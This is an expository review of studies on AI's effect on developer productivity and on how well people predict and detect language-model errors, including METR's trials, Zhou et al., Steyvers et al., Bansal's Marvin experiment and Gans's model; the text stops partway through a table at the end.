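A shopkeeper who cuts prices may not know for weeks whether it was a mistake, and even then a bad month could have other causes. Programmers get quicker feedback, because faulty code often fails a test within minutes. If people can learn where the frontier lies by using AI, experienced programmers should be among the first to do so.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how much AI tools helped experienced developers in their ordinary work. The researchers belong to METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems. They recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and contribute to, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million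 lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, averaging two hours per task.

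The researchers measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. They adjusted it for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder. Without that adjustment the slowdown would have been 34%.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
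|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers before each task | −24% |
| Estimate by the developers after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. They actually needed about 119, but after dozens of hours of work they still believed it had taken only 80.

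The developers were wrong about whether AI would shorten their tasks, even though they could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how the developers spent their time. With AI allowed, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output and reviewed it. They were also idle for somewhat more of the time.

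The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Their work also had to pass the projects' strict reviews, so the final code rarely contained mistakes. The harm from unreliable output was therefore mostly lost time, whereas at BCG it was wrong recommendations.

If an accepted suggestion saves ten minutes and a rejected one saves nothing, then at an acceptance rate of 44%, an attempt is worthwhile only if writing the prompt, waiting and reading the result take less than 4.4 minutes in total. A developer who knew which attempts would fail could skip them and spend time only on the successful ones.

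The developers were also free to work without the AI, but in the recordings they used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. If they had known which tasks it would slow down, they could have done those without it.

But the trial does not show that unpredictability caused the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unwritten knowledge about the code that the AI did not use, and the AI's low reliability. Low reliability is not the same as unpredictability, because a tool with fewer errors could have saved time even if the remaining errors were just as hard to foresee. The researchers also call their analysis of causes speculative, because the sample is too small to divide into groups reliably.

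### Objections and replies

With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues report a similar slowdown when they measure time and estimate the effect in other ways. These checks make a statistical error less likely, but they don't show whether the 16 developers are representative.

The evidence that these developers overestimated how much AI helped is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. Even at the lower end of the interval, AI made the work 2% slower, far from the 20% saving the developers believed it gave them.

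Another objection is that the developers were working on familiar codebases. Someone who has worked on a project for five years needs less help than a newcomer, and large old projects are hard for AI. Becker and colleagues agree. They found that developers slowed down more on issues they knew well, and they say AI could substantially speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. Their result is therefore weak evidence about programmers in general.

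Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers found a similar slowdown among those who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They can't rule out that people learn over a longer period, or that better prompting would have helped.

Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have accepted slower work because it was easier. In that case, AI would be more valuable to them than the time measurements suggest. The lower effort may also have made the work feel quicker, but their time estimates would still be inaccurate.

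A simpler reason experience might fail to correct such estimates is that a developer completes each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. The developer can easily notice an hour of saved typing but may forget several short waits and a failed attempt. This makes it harder to learn how much time AI saves than to learn what errors it makes. A developer who sees the same kind of bug in AI code ten times may well learn to expect it, while still misjudging the overall time saved.

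The trial doesn't test that kind of learning directly. It compares the average forecast with the average result, and developers could overestimate the benefit on every task and still know where AI helps most. Because they made a forecast for each task, the data could in principle show whether AI saved more time on the tasks where they expected it to. With 246 tasks, though, only a strong relationship would be detectable.

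### Developers who would not work without AI

The most important objection is that the tools have changed. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) published an update in February with data from 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks.

The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result is clear evidence of a speedup. Still, both estimates are much more favorable to AI than the 19% slowdown of early 2025.

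METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have been barred from using AI on a randomly chosen half of their tasks. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

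If developers hold back tasks that AI speeds up, the measured time saving can be too small. Suppose AI halves the time for 30 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 70. The true saving is 15%. If developers hold back 20 of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up, AI helps with only 10 of the 80 tasks left in the trial, and the measured saving drops to about 6%.

Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while waiting for an agent to finish, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others said AI had changed which tasks they took on, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote.

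METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this partly on conversations with the developers and calls the trial's data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The slowdown therefore should not be read as a result about current tools. The finding that users can misjudge the average benefit after weeks of use may remain true for longer, although METR has not shown that they misjudge it as badly with newer tools.

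The refusals show how much the developers valued AI, since turning down paid work is a stronger sign of conviction than a survey answer. But the developers in the first trial were also convinced of AI's value, and they were wrong about how much time it saved them. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which could be about effort as much as speed.

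One developer described holding back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Someone who can pick out such tasks beforehand knows at least part of the frontier and could delegate selectively. But the study can't show whether developers judged these tasks correctly, because they never submitted them.

METR is considering several new designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and assigned tasks, which would prevent developers from holding tasks back. Assigning tasks would make the speedup easier to measure, but developers would no longer choose what to work on, and those choices may reveal much of what they know about AI.

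## Whether people can tell where a model will fail

The tasks that programmers keep out of a trial give some hint of where they expect AI to help. Other researchers have measured such expectations directly by showing people a model's answer and asking either how the model will do on another question or whether the answer is right. Most of these experiments used models released between 2020 and 2024, so the error rates are out of date, but people's habits probably change more slowly than the models do.

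### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can try a chatbot on every question they might one day ask it, so people try a few and guess the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. Its inputs are a question *x′* and the model's answer to it. Its output is the person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer another question *x* correctly. If *f* is the model, the change in belief is

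Δ = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

where the first term is the belief after seeing the answer to *x′* and the second is the belief before. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics too, but learn nothing about its grasp of Japanese literature.

The researchers measured these changes in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from two standard tests: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which is meant to be difficult for language models. Together they cover 79 kinds of task. The survey did not name the model.

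In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people did not change their estimate. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 examples.

BERT could predict the changes fairly well. On 492 pairs held back for testing, it reached an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the probability that the model scores a pair that changed people's minds higher than one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. GPT-4 reached 0.64, but it was given only ten examples, while BERT had trained on more than 18,000.

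People are more likely to change their minds about a model after a wrong answer than after a right one. BERT estimated the average probability of a change at 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. For example, people learn little about whether a model knows chemistry when it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but they are more likely to revise their view of its chemistry knowledge if it gets that question wrong.

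People sensibly expect someone who answers one question correctly to get similar or easier ones right, but the same inference can fail with AI. The largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, correctly calculated a quantity in economics but got a sum with small whole numbers wrong. It worked out who was playing where in one football puzzle but not in an almost identical one. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

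### Why a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker model can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first.

Suppose a user has 40 problems in arithmetic, 30 in single-variable calculus and 30 in multivariable calculus. Each right answer gains 1 point and each wrong one loses *L*. With the weaker model, the user soon notices that it can only do arithmetic, delegates those 40 problems and gains 40. With the stronger model, the user sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all mathematics and delegates everything. It gets 70 right and 30 wrong, so the user scores 70 − 30*L*. The two models are equally useful if *L* is 1. If *L* is 20, as in the earlier 100-task example, the user scores −530 with the stronger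 model.

On a fixed test of all 100 problems, the stronger model would score 70 and the weaker one 40. The stronger model does worse in use only because its success with hard problems changes what the user delegates. A user who knew about the gap would do the single-variable problems without the model and gain 70.

To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers compared eight of them with people's expectations, as estimated by BERT. For each pair of questions they calculated

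score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the estimated belief that it will, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. A user for whom a wrong answer costs *α* times what a right one gains should delegate only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*), which is the threshold in the first column.

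| Confidence needed to delegate | Alpaca 7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, which leads people to overuse them when errors have serious consequences.

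The argument describes something that could happen, but these numbers are weak evidence that it happened with GPT-4. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the questions that the model gets wrong. The table implies that people gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, differing by one or two percentage points. Each score rests on 500 sampled pairs, so that difference could easily be chance. The rescaling also means that making fewer mistakes adds almost nothing to GPT-4's score at this threshold. And a user who required 99% confidence would not delegate a question that they thought the model had a 60% chance of getting right.

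### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

A likely reason for these wrong guesses is that people judge AI as they would judge a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, while the average person solved 67%. Whether ChatGPT solved a problem was not correlated with how difficult people found it.

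The researchers then paid participants for accurately predicting how a randomly chosen person or ChatGPT would do on a problem. When the share of people who failed a problem was ten points higher, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They expected a problem's difficulty for people to matter about half as much for ChatGPT, but it did not matter. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

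This habit can produce both kinds of delegation error. A success on a hard problem makes people too willing to delegate easy ones, and a silly mistake discourages them from using a system that is good at other things. Dreyfuss and Raux observed the second effect when they showed current and expecting parents useless answers from Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. One group saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. The other saw equally useless but stranger answers, such as a recommendation of baby food.

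Of the parents who saw the plausible mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, Dewey, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Only about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about six (1.3%) in the second went on to use it, so the effect on actual use is much less certain. Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so the parents who turned it down because of a strange mistake were probably delegating too little.

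### No safe range of difficulty

Assuming that AI finds the same questions hard as people do would cause little harm if models failed only on questions that people find hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is the case for 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM families. The newest models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, date from 2023.

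| Domain | Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | Digits to carry |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city near another city | 2,341 | How obscure the city is |
| Science | Answer basic to graduate-level questions | 1,544 | Human judgments |
| Transforms | Reformat or edit given information | 730 | Length of text and amount of change |

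The researchers used a survey to help convert each measure into a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom participants expected to fail. They asked the models every question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model's failures are confined to the harder questions. It is perfect when the model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. This is stricter than a correlation between difficulty and failure. Suppose one model's accuracy falls steadily from 90% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest, while another is always right on the easier half and always wrong on the harder half. Both average 50%, and difficulty predicts the success of both. But if an error does 20 times as much harm as a success does good, a user needs accuracy above 95.2%, so they can delegate half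 the questions to the second model and none to the first.

The real models were more like the first one. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, except for BLOOM on addition, but the models also failed on very easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It came closest to a safe range in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

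A model can also protect users by not answering, which Zhou and colleagues call avoidance. This includes refusals, evasions and output that does not answer the question. The earlier models avoided many questions. Later models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, avoided fewer and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The models also did not reliably avoid more questions as difficulty rose.

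Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, declines 38 and gets two wrong, while another answers 85 correctly and gets 15 wrong. If the user accepts every answer, and each correct answer earns 1 point while each error loses 20, the first model scores 60 − 40 = 20. The second scores 85 − 300 = −215, even though it answers more questions correctly.

Much of the older models' avoidance was nonsensical output rather than an admission of uncertainty, so anyone could see that they had failed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the change came from developers' goals, since training usually penalized answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

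### Recognizing a wrong answer

Users who cannot predict a failure may still notice it when they read the answer. In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues asked people to mark models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake, which the researchers treat as a human supervision error, is to accept a wrong answer as correct. This was rare enough to be safe only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. People could recognise hard questions but still often accepted wrong answers to them. The participants were mostly not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

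*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models had information that could have helped people tell when an answer was wrong. A language model assigns a probability to its answer, but users normally see only the text. The researchers compared this probability with the estimates of 301 people who read the model's explanation and judged how likely the answer was to be right.

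They measured discrimination by AUC, here the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question | Multiple choice | Multiple choice | Short answer |
| Model's hidden probability | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People reading the usual explanation | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.592 |

The models' own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well, while people did only slightly better than guessing. People were also too confident in the models' answers. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

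Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would overestimate it here. The choice of questions is less of a problem for measuring discrimination, which does not depend on people's average confidence.

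In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34, while some answers had no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

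Uncertain wording lowered people's confidence, so matching a model's wording to its internal probability might help people judge its answers. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can look up the correct one, ask an expert or leave the question unanswered.

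A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide, even if users see all of it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of confidence signals at 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means discarding more than half of its correct ones. Users would see fewer errors but have to do much more of the work themselves.

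### Reasoning models and agents

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but seeing it doesn't necessarily help users spot errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), users who saw the reasoning judged 64.5% of answers correct, and 41.9% of those were wrong, so users accepted errors in about 27 of every 100 answers. These figures depend on how many wrong answers the experiment contained, but users accepted more answers when they saw reasoning or an explanation. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest when the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer.

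Users find some flaws in reasoning harder to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants missed omissions and still reported high trust or agreement in 35% to 42% of cases. For contradictions and invented facts, the share was 9% to 14%. GPT-4's mistake at BCG was also an omission, since it overlooked a crucial point in the interviews.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 puzzles that ask for the most plausible explanation of something. The puzzles that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too, with a correlation of 0.67 between the share of people and the share of models that solved each one. People were right 84.6% of the time on puzzles that at least three-quarters of the models solved, and 48.7% of the time on puzzles that at least three-quarters of the models failed.

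*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found a weaker relationship for code that is deliberately hard to read. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.47 for small reasoning models and close to zero for models trained mainly to write code or follow instructions.

So a user's sense of difficulty may be a better guide to where reasoning models fail than to where older ones do, at least within one kind of task. But users still can't assume a model will get easy puzzles right, because it can fail on some of them even if it fails more often on hard ones. And if people do badly on the same puzzles as the models, they will have trouble catching the errors. Perceived difficulty is still an unreliable guide across different kinds of task, as GPT-6 Astra's poor results on everyday pictures show.

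Zhou and colleagues have also published dozens of examples of newer models failing easy questions or answering ones beyond their ability. These models were released after their main study and include OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. The examples are anecdotal, so they show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

With agents, users also have to guess how the system will interpret a request. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some first-time users thought they had to give an agent one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole job. Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed is not a dependable substitute for experience. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time.

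### Whether people can learn what to expect

One objection is that people are new to these systems and will learn to predict their failures. A single survey answer or 40 trivia questions give them little chance to learn. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people more practice, with 60 mathematics problems that they could delegate either to a person or to ChatGPT. After each choice, participants learned whether the one they chose had solved the problem, and they earned a small bonus if it had.

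Half the problems were labelled blue and half green. ChatGPT solved 66% of the problems of each colour, while people solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones. The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to people and green ones to ChatGPT. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each colour.

The way a system is presented can affect how well people learn its limits. Among participants who saw an AI with a name and a typewriter effect, like a commercial chatbot, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave ChatGPT everything. Among those who were told the AI was a neutral "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave ChatGPT everything.

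Treating AI like a person may not explain all of the remaining over-delegation. Someone who gave 15 blue problems to people and 15 to ChatGPT would, by luck alone, see ChatGPT do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time. Over-delegating also lost few correct answers. Giving ChatGPT all 20 final problems would yield 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 without ChatGPT. But chance cannot easily explain the difference between the two presentations, because the researchers assigned them at random.

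The experiment shows that many people can learn to delegate selectively under favourable conditions. Coloured labels showed participants which problems belonged together, and the feedback was immediate and always correct. In ordinary work, users have to find the groups themselves and may never learn that an answer was wrong. The experiment also had no group that practised without feedback, so it is unclear how much the feedback contributed.

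Other experiments suggest that people learn slowly about an AI's abilities. Participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. People who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more, while knowing more about AI in general had no reliable effect on delegation. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

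There is little evidence on whether warnings help. The Kenyan entrepreneurs heard at the start that some of the advice might be wrong, and the weaker performers still lost money, but the trial had no unwarned group for comparison. A general warning also doesn't help users tell good answers from bad ones. It may make them trust both less, which would reduce over-delegation but increase under-delegation. A warning that named the kinds of task a system fails on could work better, if the failures are systematic enough to list.

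Developers could also adapt the models to people. Zhou and colleagues propose training models to make fewer errors on questions that people find easy and fewer errors that people overlook. Developers could also use Vafa and colleagues' survey data to predict which questions users will expect a model to answer after seeing it answer another correctly, and then test the model on those questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead rates the demands of each task so that a separate program can predict whether a given model will succeed.

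What users learn about one model may not hold for its successor. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at hard questions but not clearly more reliable on easy ones, so someone who had learned to trust GPT-3.5 only with easy questions would have gained little from the upgrade. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating their survey over time, because people may generalize differently as they get to know the models.

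## Holding accuracy fixed: a laboratory experiment and an economic model

Language models differ in both how often they fail and how predictable their failures are, so comparing two of them cannot show which difference matters more for delegation. An experiment with a simulated assistant can, in principle, vary one while holding the other fixed, and so can an economic model.

### Marvin and the assembly line

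In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game around a simulated assistant called Marvin. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to decide whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could either accept it or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned the worker nothing.

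| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%.

Workers could not learn to spot defects themselves, because the software randomly set which objects counted as defective. They could earn money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, and they saw the result of their choice after every round.

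Marvin's mistakes followed a rule about visible features such as colour, shape and size. Bansal and colleagues call the line between what an AI system gets right and wrong its error boundary. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker in that version soon learned to reject small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds, and one more mistake on a red circle, the worker realized that colour was irrelevant and made almost no further errors. Workers' average earnings also moved closer over time to what someone who knew the rule would have earned.

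### Simple, complicated and noisy rules

The researchers changed the rule to see what made it harder to learn. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two combinations of features, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on only one. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider.

The experiment also varied how consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule. Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that matched the rule, depending on the version, and on none of the others. In all three versions workers learned, and the share who chose the better action rose towards 100%, but they found the noisier rules harder. When Marvin failed on only 70% of the matching objects, fewer than half of the workers trusted it in many of the rounds where it was right.

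In the hardest version, Marvin failed on 85% of the matching objects and 15% of the others. Workers barely improved, and even late in the game only about half chose the better action.

### Whether accuracy was really constant

Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems "with exactly the same accuracy" can lead to different team performance. However, they do not report Marvin's accuracy in each version. Their software can control it, so they may have adjusted the mix of objects to keep it constant. If they did not, and every combination of features was equally common, the versions would have differed considerably:

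| Objects Marvin gets wrong | Error rate | Accepting everything, per 100 objects | Best possible result, per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares | 25% | −$1.00 | +$3.00 |
| Red squares and small circles | 50% | −$6.00 | +$2.00 |
| 70% of red squares | 17.5% | +$0.50 | +$3.00 |
| 85% of red squares, 15% of everything else | 32.5% | −$2.50 | +$0.75 |

Even a worker who knew the rule perfectly would then earn a third less with the two-part rule than with the simple one, so some of the difference between those versions could come from lower accuracy.

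The hardest version also gave workers little reason to learn. Whatever the mix of objects, accepting Marvin's answer on a "safe" object earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. Workers who pressed "compute" every time therefore lost little, so the poor results may partly reflect caution.

The comparison by number of features better separates predictability from accuracy. If Marvin fails on red squares, giving the objects a third or fourth feature doesn't change how many red squares there are. Marvin is as accurate as before, but workers have more possible explanations for each mistake, and they earn less. The version that errs on 70% of matching objects makes fewer errors than the version without randomness does on the same objects, so a higher error rate cannot explain why workers trusted this version less.

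The experiment had only 25 workers in each version. The researchers removed the bottom quarter of performers to exclude people who were not trying, but some of those removed may have tried and never learned the rule. If so, the results make learning look easier than it was.

### Later tests

There seems to be no exact replication. According to the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. But several related experiments bear on the same question.

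*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment in which workers learned where an AI system failed and then, halfway through, received a more accurate version. Teams did better if the new version made no new kinds of error, but they did worse than with no update if it failed on objects the old one had handled correctly, because workers had to relearn where the system failed. This is stronger evidence than a comparison at equal accuracy, because the results got worse even though the system became more accurate. The loss was at least partly temporary, as performance stabilized after the disruption.

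Another experiment left the AI system unchanged and gave some people more information about it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants classified items with no help, with an AI system, or with the same system and descriptions of how it behaved on particular groups of items. The system's accuracy was the same with or without the descriptions, so any gain from adding them must have come from how people used its answers. In one task, access to the system did not significantly improve people's accuracy, but access with the descriptions did, although people still did worse than the system would have done by itself. In another, people were already right about 90% of the time without help, which left little room for improvement. The benefit also varied between groups of items, from none to a significant gain.

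The newest of these experiments tested whether people's reliance on an AI tool depends on where its errors fall. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and a success earned them 50 cents.

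The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 for those who had seen it fail on hard ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people more.

But this experiment varied how surprising the errors were, not how predictable they were. As Anthis and colleagues point out, "it fails on simple diagrams" is probably about as easy to learn as "it fails on complex ones". They give the example of a calculator. Its abilities are very unlike a person's, but people use it without hesitation because they know what it can do.

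Averaging the bids also hides selective delegation. Someone who has noticed that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two adjustments can cancel out in the average. To test predictability, the researchers would need a third group that saw the same number of errors without a pattern. As a next step, they recommend studying how easily people learn the pattern.

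The bids also changed surprisingly little with the error rate. If the tool's success rate had carried over to the new diagrams, a chance at 50 cents would have been worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. Bids fell by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may have expected different success rates.

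### Knowledge as points on a line

These experiments show that predictability can affect how well people use AI, but they don't show when it matters more than the average error rate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) addresses that question mathematically.

In his model, every task is a point on a line, and similar tasks lie close together. The right answer to each task is a number that varies along the line as Brownian motion, a random path in which the expected squared difference between two answers equals the distance between their tasks. Neighbouring tasks therefore have similar answers, but a small step along the line can change the answer in an unexpected direction.

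The AI system has the right answer at some points, scattered at random with an average density of λ per unit of length. Between two such points it draws a straight line, which is the best guess available. If the gap has length *X* and a task lies a fraction *t* of the way across, the expected squared error is

*σ*² = *X* · *t*(1 − *t*)

The error is zero at either end of the gap, rises to *X*/4 in the middle, and averages *X*/6 across the gap.

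The average gap between points is 1/λ, so it is tempting to conclude that the average error is 1/(6λ). That is too low by half, because a task is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one. Gans illustrates this with a bridge made of 2-metre and 8-metre spans in equal numbers. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

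0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why passengers tend to wait longer than half the average interval between buses, since more of them arrive during the long intervals.

For points scattered at random, the average length of the gap that a task falls into is the mean of *X*² divided by the mean of *X*, where *X* is the length of a gap. This equals (2/λ²)/(1/λ) = 2/λ, twice the average gap length of 1/λ. The expected error on a random task is one sixth of 2/λ, or 1/(3λ).

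### When a blind user should adopt the system

The user gets a payoff of

*U* = 1 − *σ*²/*q*

from delegating a task and 0 from not using the AI. The number *q* is the error at which the two are equally good. It is small when mistakes do a lot of harm or are expensive to check, and large when they matter little.

A blind user in the model knows the average error but not the error on any particular task. Delegating everything yields 1 − 1/(3λ*q*) per task on average. If

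*R* = 3λ*q*

the payoff is 1 − 1/*R*, and the user should adopt the system only if *R* is at least 1. *R* is simply the tolerable error divided by the average error. At *R* = 2, the system's average error is half of what the stakes allow.

Now consider a user who can see the expected error on each task before deciding. Gans calls this user "calibrated", but "informed" is a better word, because the advantage lies in being able to sort good tasks from bad. The informed user delegates only tasks with *σ*² ≤ *q* and gets 0 on the others. With *a* = *t*(1 − *t*), the average payoff is

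*U*<sub>informed</sub> = ∫₀¹ [ 1 − 6*a*/*R* + (1 + 6*a*/*R*) · e<sup>−*R*/(3*a*)</sup> ] d*t*

The integral averages over positions in the gap, and the exponential term comes from the random lengths of the gaps. Putting numbers into the formulas gives the following payoffs per task. The last column shows the payoff a blind user could get from a system with half the average error, given the option of not using it.

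| *R* | Blind user delegates everything | Informed user | Share the informed user delegates | Blind user, average error halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
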